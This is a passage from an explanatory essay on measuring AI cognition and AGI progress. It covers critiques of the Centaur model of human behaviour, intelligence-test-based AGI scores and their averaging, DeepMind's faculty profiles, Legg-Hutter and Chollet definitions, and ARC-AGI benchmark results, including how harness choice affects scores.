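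Centaur is also poorly suited to representing a particular group, such as pensioners or people on low incomes. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 does not yet include information such as participants' ages, personalities and incomes, and that most participants came from rich Western countries. A market researcher who wanted to know how pensioners would react to a new bank charge would therefore still need to survey pensioners.

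### Competence and performance

Competence is what a person or machine can do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who writes 54 for seven times eight may still know how to multiply. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s, when he separated people's knowledge of their language from the slips they make when tired or distracted.

A model can score below its competence, for instance because a question is badly worded for it, or above its competence if the text gives away the answer. A fair comparison therefore requires the same instructions, practice, time and materials for models and people, so that any remaining difference in scores comes from what they are able to do.

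Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's comparisons with people do not meet this requirement. In the Go/No-Go task, one of the experiments in Psych-101, participants press a key when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. The signals come quickly, so people sometimes press before they can stop themselves. Centaur receives a written description of each signal instead, so hasty key presses cannot cause mistakes in its version. Orr and colleagues point out that Binz and colleagues have never given the text version to people. If people hardly ever made mistakes on it, Centaur would be reproducing errors that its own version of the task gives no reason to make.

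The best-known test against Centaur has a similar problem. Cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that the model could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that they could get it to respond in one millisecond, far faster than any person, according to a Science news story reposted by Kritik Bakis, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways.

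But the digits stay in the text that Centaur receives, and a person with the list in front of them could also repeat 256 digits. The task tests people's memory but not Centaur's, so the result does not show that Centaur has a better memory. The result still supports Bowers's main point, because many human errors come from forgetting. A model that never has to remember anything can reproduce those errors only by learning where people make them, and it may misplace them in an unfamiliar task.

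Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

1. They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
2. They removed everything except the keys that people had pressed.
3. They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained.

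Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks after the first and third changes, and on two after the second. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. They add that it did better with the original text in every case, so it makes some use of the context.

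The false instruction to press J every time is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur predicts what a participant will do next, and the text showed that the participant was not always pressing J. A person asked to predict the next key would ignore the instruction too. A better test would give the new instruction to people as well, then have Centaur make all the choices itself to see whether it followed the instruction as they did. Liu and Ding's results do show that a good prediction score is poor evidence of understanding, since Centaur can get one without the instructions.

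Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators had not replied to questions about these findings by publication. Their use of Centaur shows more clearly how they respond to the broader complaint that it explains nothing about the mind.

### From prediction to process

Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently. Orr and colleagues add that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict the behaviour of people who had such memories.

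Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur predicts people specifically. In a set of economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players 35% of the time. This suggests that the finished model is adapted to people. Orr and colleagues object to the method, which might have produced an equally good model of the artificial players if the training data had come from them.

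Some experiments let researchers infer a decision process from behaviour. In the spaceship version of the two-step task, a participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other rocket's planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the first rocket flies to the second rocket's planet and the participant finds treasure there. A participant who just repeats what worked will take the first rocket again, while one who plans will take the second, because it is more likely to return to that planet. Researchers can use this next choice to help distinguish the two strategies, but they need many rounds because anyone may pick a rocket on a whim.

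Centaur's choices in this task resemble both kinds of thinking. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that this resemblance is not enough to attribute either kind to Centaur. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. They gave other language models reference material on how the task's rewards worked, without training them on it, and these models scored close to Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the scores by a different method, so they warn that the comparison is not exact.

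They also checked whether Centaur has what psychologists think people need for the task. It keeps track of earlier events, but it has no human-like limit on its memory, does not adjust its weights after each reward, and has no explicit mechanism for planning. The point about planning is the least certain, because a network can acquire structure that nobody designed, as the network trained on Othello moves did.

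Binz and colleagues agree that Centaur is not yet a theory, and propose using it to find one. In their example, people chose between two products based on ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule predicted people's choices better than earlier theories but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In all of them, people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings, because a more reliable expert had rated it positively. A new rule that combined both considerations predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

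This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless to psychology. But the explanation is in the new rule, which anyone can read and test. Centaur's contribution was to show that something was left to explain, and it could have done this however much its internal workings differ from a person's. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues have since developed the method further.

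### Comparing models with brains

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people, who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted an equation that predicted brain activity from Centaur's internal activity at the same point in the task, then tested it on scans they had held back. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, although Centaur's extra training had included no brain data. In a second test, with five people who read 1,000 short sentences, Centaur's average correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

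Llama's activity also predicted the scans to some extent. Da Pelo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Schrimpf and others of language models that had not been trained to imitate people in experiments. The models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting people's brain responses to sentences.

Such a match shows that a model's internal activity contains information related to brain activity, but this may be only because both register the same events. If a signal in the brain and a signal in the model both change whenever the participant finds treasure, an equation can link them even if the brain and the model use that information differently. Da Pelo and colleagues got a high similarity to the same scans from a language model with reference material, without using its internal activity.

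Stronger evidence would come from interfering with the process. When people have to hold other things in mind during the two-step task, they plan less and more often repeat whatever was last rewarded. If researchers found internal activity in Centaur that seemed to represent which rocket usually goes where, they could disrupt it. If Centaur then planned less but still repeated rewarded choices, that would be a reason to think it had been planning somewhat as people do.

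## Scoring AI on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure

Experiments such as the two-step task examine one kind of decision. Intelligence tests measure much more, combining results from short tasks on words, numbers, shapes and memory into scores for a person's broader abilities. Two groups of researchers have proposed testing machines against lists of human abilities to see how much of the human range machines have.

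### How test scores become abilities

One of these lists comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers developed the theory over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why people's scores on different tests are correlated.

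Suppose 1,000 people take two tests of knowledge (vocabulary and general facts) and two tests with shapes (mentally rotating and folding them). Scores on the two knowledge tests have a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Scores on the two shape tests also have a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and a shape test is only 0.32.

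Two factors would explain this pattern, one for knowledge and one for visual processing. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with its own factor, two tests of the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tests of different factors have half that correlation, so the factors must correlate at 0.5. This means people who know a lot also tend to be better with shapes. Psychologists explain this with a more general factor, g, above the other two.

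Applied to far more tests, the same method produces a hierarchy of abilities. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as visual processing, are above them, and g is at the top. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this scheme.

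Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If everybody passed all four tests, there would be no correlations to explain, however much thinking the tests required.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth, and proficiency means skill in each area. They adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, so a system with all the abilities scores 100%. They left out physical skills and specialised know-how for particular jobs.

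| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
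| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
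| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Each domain's ten points cover several narrower abilities. Science, for example, accounts for two of the general knowledge points. A model can earn both by getting the top grade in Advanced Placement exams in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. American secondary school students take these exams for university credit. To earn the two points for common sense, a model must score more than 85% on one set of questions about physical situations and more than 80% on another about everyday morality, without a search engine.

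A model usually has to pass a set of questions to show that it has an ability, but passing is not sufficient, because the questions may have been in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to reword the questions or try similar ones. For some abilities they provide only a description and a few examples, and the examiner has to judge. They accept that different examiners may reach different totals.

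GPT-5 improved most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and each lost four points for frequently inventing facts. GPT-5 also scored zero for reasoning about pictures and for adapting to an unstated rule, which the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures. Centaur did badly on the same test.

Both models scored low on speed, even though they got full marks for reading, writing and calculating quickly. The other seven speed tests mostly involve images, sounds or moving a pointer. GPT-4 could not do these at all, and GPT-5 did them slowly.

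OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer model, so 57% should not be taken as the score of current systems. The gap in memory, however, remained in February 2026, when Hassabis said that developers still released models "kind of frozen", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

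Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree would not be enough to reach it. A good lawyer who has forgotten her calculus would score below 100%. The score is easy to misunderstand, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes 100% as the human level.

### What an average hides

A person who could form no new memories would be severely disabled, however good they were at mathematics. In the total, though, GPT-5's full marks for mathematics make up for its zero in memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten domains, each between 0 and 1, the generalized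 mean is:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weakest domains more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

Suppose a machine scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.01 in the tenth.

| p | Type of mean | Calculation | Result |
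|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (ordinary average) | (9 × 0.9 + 0.01) ÷ 10 | 81% |
| 0 | Geometric | (0.9⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) | 57% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 10 ÷ (9 ÷ 0.9 + 1 ÷ 0.01) | 9% |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | The lowest score | 1% |

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which would give this machine about 51%. On the same measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

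A score of zero makes the result zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth. This choice greatly affects the result. If the replacement were one hundredth, the same calculation would give GPT-5 about 36%. Nobody knows whether a model that stores no memories has a millionth or a hundredth of a person's ability to store them, and the question may not make sense.

Most of GPT-5's fall comes from this one domain, memory storage. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be three points higher than GPT-5's, but it would score about 55% on Fourati's measure, compared with GPT-5's 24%. Anyone tracking progress by this measure would see very little for years, then a sudden leap when engineers partly solved one problem.

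Fourati thinks even 24% is too high, because Hendrycks and colleagues also used ordinary averages within each domain. In auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words, so using a geometric mean cuts its score from 60% to nearly zero. This takes the principle too far, because an interpreter with no sense of rhythm would also score nearly zero for auditory processing.

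Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. But the percentage of puzzles a model solves is a different quantity from a percentage of human ability. If the puzzles had been much easier, the same model would have scored well above 24%.

The better argument for penalising gaps is that abilities depend on one another. In people, for example, a poor working memory limits reasoning. But one missing ability does not limit everything else a machine does, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics without storing any long-term memories. How much a gap matters depends on the work. A system that translates correspondence one letter at a time may never need long-term memory, but an assistant on a month-long project would need it constantly.

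Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned that the total could mislead. They note that a system could score 90% overall but have a form of "amnesia" because it scores zero for memory storage, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. For example, developers give a model a very long text because it cannot remember earlier sessions, or a search engine because it cannot reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues think that relying on long texts is expensive and will fail on work that takes days or weeks. If so, the lack of memory will show in the system's results. But if a system reliably remembered a client's wishes for a year by consulting notes, someone who judged it by its behaviour would have no reason to call its memory an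 illusion.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's researchers avoid the problem of averaging by not calculating a total score. In 2023 they proposed a framework, Levels of AGI, which ranked systems by the percentage of people they outperform and treated capability and generality as separate scales. A chess program would be near the top for capability and near the bottom for generality. Todd considers that framework vague because it required an AGI to do "a wide range" of tasks without listing them.

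The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues does list the abilities. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list, and each draws on several of the others.

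This list is based less closely on the human brain than the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections. It includes memory as a single faculty, because separate short-term and long-term stores may be peculiar to people.

The proposed test has three stages:

1. Researchers give the system many tasks aimed at particular faculties, in a variety of formats and levels of difficulty. They keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent group checks both the tasks and the results.
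2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and they present the ten results side by side as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. In their own scheme, a score of 70% means that the system did better than 70% of adults.

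Most of the sample would not score above the median in all ten faculties. Half are above it in any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. People's abilities are correlated, so the true share would be larger, but still less than half. A machine that fell slightly below the median in two faculties would therefore be in the same position as many ordinary adults. Hardly any of them, however, would share GPT-5's inability to store memories.

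Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because a model on its own may behave quite differently from the product people use. This makes some results harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz mostly measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving the people in the sample the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

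So far the framework is mainly a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. As a first step towards profiling real systems, Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Entrants designed tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where existing tests were weakest. The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and offered $200,000 in prizes. Lothian (2026), who entered a test of executive functions, describes the aim in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* as separating real problem solving from the recall of training data.

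One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. The test has a model state how confident it is, then checks whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. A model may correctly state that it is uncertain and still answer as if it were certain. The researchers tried GAUGE on eight models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts, but the press release includes no scores.

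Google DeepMind launched another test on Kaggle in November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that it has 544 prompts and checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. Burnell and colleagues had noted that a model can give very different answers to the same question on different occasions. If a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly each time, it has only a 77% chance of being right five times in a row. The exam may help show how far one can trust a single result, but it covers only reliability on easy questions and does not replace tests of the ten faculties.

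### Whether the tests measure the same abilities in machines

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines. GPT-4 scored zero for recognising letters, which includes counting the r's in "raspberry", yet it earned two of the three points for reading comprehension and all three for writing. These results would be surprising in a child, because people use letters to learn to read. A language model receives text in chunks that are often whole words, so it can follow a sentence without being able to spell its words.

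The same problem affects the broad abilities. In people, a vocabulary test predicts reasoning fairly well, perhaps because people who pick up many words from ordinary life are good at working things out. A language model has read far more than any person could, so its vocabulary is a much weaker predictor of how it would handle a new problem. GPT-4 scored eight of the ten points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning. Tests of working memory have a similar weakness, as Centaur's result on the list of 256 digits showed.

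Some evidence suggests that abilities are correlated in AI systems too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. A high score on one test may therefore predict high scores on others, but the reason may differ from the one in people. Children's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, not because one affects the other. Similarly, training a model on vocabulary tests may raise only its vocabulary score.

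Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because, they write, people are "the only existing example of general intelligence". They test each ability separately, so they do not have to assume that a model with a good vocabulary can reason.

This is a good defence of the list. If AGI means matching people, the abilities people have are the right ones to check, whether or not they form the same factors in machines. It is a weaker defence of the individual tests, because each must still measure the same ability in a machine as in a person. The list may also have gaps, since a theory built on differences between people explains little about things almost every adult can do, and a machine may fail at those.

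Burnell and colleagues acknowledge construct validity as one of three main sources of uncertainty in their results, along with the quality of the tasks and the randomness of the models' answers. They expect that some human abilities will not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

They also say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. One could check this by comparing systems that had similar amounts of training but different planning scores. If the better planners also completed more long projects, the test would be measuring something useful. Otherwise, it might only be measuring practice at planning puzzles.

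## Tests of learning on unfamiliar problems

Lists of human faculties may be a poor guide to a machine with different strengths. Two well-known definitions of intelligence don't require a system to resemble people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure how well a system would do across all the environments a computer could simulate. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

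### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter thought that most of the 70-odd definitions of intelligence they had collected shared a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything it has seen so far |
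| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward, such as a maze that pays a point at the exit |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer program could produce |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
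| Υ(π) | The agent's intelligence |

If the shortest program for a game is 10 bits long, the game has a weight of 1 in 1,024. At 20 bits, the weight is about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count for more, for much the same reason that scientists prefer simple hypotheses. A system still scores higher if it does well in many environments. Deep Blue would score close to zero because it would collect hardly any reward outside chess.

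Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and K is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which of them will never produce anything. Researchers can only estimate the score. For example, Legg and Joel Veness did so in 2011 by running an agent in a random sample of environments.

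K also depends on a human choice, because a program's length varies with the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of language. This is a version of the task-weight problem described in *The Relativity of AGI*.

The formula also does not measure how an agent gained its ability. If programmers gave an agent the solutions to thousands of environments, it would score as well as an agent that worked them out itself.

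### Intelligence as efficient learning

That last gap is Chollet's starting point. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with more training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

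Priors are the information the system has before it starts a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system has trained on.

Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game. Both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge, and each practice round adds one unit of experience. One needs 5 rounds and the other 80. If skill and difficulty are both 1, the quick learner scores 1 ÷ (20 + 5) = 0.04 and the slow one 1 ÷ (20 + 80) = 0.01. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, their play would count equally once both had learned the game, but the slow learner would lose credit for the reward missed while learning.

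Chollet's full formula measures priors, experience and difficulty by program length, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. A practical test has to hold some of these quantities steady and measure the rest.

People come to a new puzzle already knowing that objects don't vanish when something passes in front of them. To make the comparison with machines fair, Chollet limited his puzzles to "Core Knowledge", a set of basic ideas about objects, space and goals that psychologists think people have from infancy. He also thought a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and he chose the human range. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run his tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Under this definition, a machine may learn by any process, but humans are still the standard for the tasks, the starting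 knowledge and the pass mark.

### A worked puzzle

Chollet published his first set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids and must work out the output for a new input. In the invented example below, R, G and Y stand for red, green and yellow, # for grey and a dot for black.

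```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test
Input     R . . # .     . . . . .     Y . . . #
          . . . . .     G . # . .     . R . . .
          G . . . .     R . . . .     G # . . .
```

Output    R R R # .     . . . . .     ?
          . . . . .     G G # . .
          G G G G G     R R R R R
```

Most people would probably conclude from the two examples that a coloured square spreads to the right until a grey one blocks it. The first example alone might suggest that red spreads for three squares and green for five, but in the second, green stops early and red reaches the edge. The blocking rule gives YYYY#, .RRRR and G#... as the rows of the answer, even though neither example contained yellow.

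Another rule, copying each row's first color rightward until it reaches grey, fits both examples just as well. In the test, it would erase the red square in the middle row and leave the whole row black, because that row starts with black. Logic doesn't decide between the two rules. People who prefer the first do so because they see a red object moving, which is the kind of prior Chollet wanted both people and machines to bring to the test.

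According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test in the series, people spend about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made little progress until late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to do well. People spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

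Practice may account for much of these scores. ARC's designers believe that developers have, by accident or on purpose, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. They cite a version of Google's Gemini 3 that received a puzzle as bare digits and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but nobody had told the model that the puzzle came from ARC. Because the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones, a model with enough practice needed to generalise less, so the same score would indicate less intelligence by Chollet's formula.

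### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require what the player learned on the easy early ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games and kept 110 private, making the private ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

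To check that people could finish the games, the designers paid members of the public to play them at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

The score counts moves, so that a system cannot do well by trying everything. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A machine's score for the level is:

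(human baseline ÷ machine's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 moves and the machine takes 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%. Later levels count for more. Here is how an imaginary machine would score on a five-level game.

| Level | Human baseline | Machine's moves | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
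| 3 | 30 | 24 | 115% (reduced from 156%) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Did not finish | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |
| **Game** | | | **50%** | **15** | **7.51** |

The game score is 7.51 ÷ 15, or about 50%. A further rule stops quick play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones, so with only the last level missing, this machine could not have scored more than 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

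A machine that finished every level of every game with twice the baseline number of moves would score 25%, so the percentage is not the share of games that a machine can finish. To save money, the official test stops a machine at five times the baseline, so any level it finishes scores at least 4%.

### From 0.5% to 100%

At first, even the best models scored close to zero. The April revision of the paper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the top scorer, at 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports 0.25% for the same model in March, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and beating it earned no extra credit. The scoring rule changed between the two reports, which may explain some of the difference. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic below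 0.5%.

Then scores rose quickly. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% with a second harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The most recent scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a minor outlet's news report on the foundation's 4 December announcement.

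| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't include the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%. Its figures for the other recent models in the table were obtained with the adapter, so this one presumably was too.

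TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest parts disappeared as well.

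OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and the record was summarised instead of cut when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The adapter that ARC Prize later used for Astra does the same two things.

Limited memory seems to have held Astra back more than a lack of thinking time. It scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", but 34 percentage points lower with the standard harness and maximum effort.

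So which score is Astra's? It depends on what one wants to compare:

- **One model with another.** The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and each has to decide for itself which notes to keep. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage this.
- **A product with a person.** The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter gives a model something similar, and its customers can use the same features.

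The choice can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but slightly behind it on the adapter. Fable may lead on the standard harness because it takes better notes. That is a real ability, but it matters less to someone whose software already stores everything. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say the adapter compensates for a missing memory.

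Other harnesses contain help with the games themselves, so a high score with one of them mostly reflects its designers' work. A team at Duke University built a harness around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about how to play, and it raised scores on private games that OpenAI's engineers should not have seen.

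A harness may also supply tools. In another trial, Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program to predict where guards would patrol. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players did not even have a notepad.

### How close the comparison with people is

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra surpassed people on this measure of efficiency. Several details affect how significant this result is.

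The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means only that at least two people in ten finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set, so a score of 100% is well above an ordinary person's. If that estimate is right, Astra probably beat the average tester even with the standard harness, because it scored 62.7% on the private games, which are harder.

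Counting moves also leaves out time and money. A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The people had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game and earned a $5 bonus for finishing it, however many moves they took, so they had some reason to press keys and see what happened. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while a human attempt cost about $13, plus any bonus.

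People see each frame as a picture, whereas models receive it as text, a grid of 4,096 numbers. ARC's designers think this makes little difference, since models with the right strategy can play well from the numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, which attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning. If that is right, some of the early scores near zero were due more to poor perception than to poor learning.

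The biggest omission from the ARC-AGI-3 score is training. The score counts only what happens after the game starts, whereas Chollet's formula divides by all of a learner's relevant experience. Astra may need half as many moves as a person because it learns more efficiently, or because it has read and practised far more. The designers warned that a developer could train a model on thousands of games that imitate those in the test. ARC Prize reports no sign of this in Astra comparable to the colour code in Gemini's reasoning, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

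*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes much smaller networks, with only 7 million weights and no general training beforehand, that were competitive on the puzzles. Faisal mentions one with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 solves far more puzzles, but it draws on vastly more experience, so the small network might be the more intelligent of the two by Chollet's formula.

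### Has AGI arrived?

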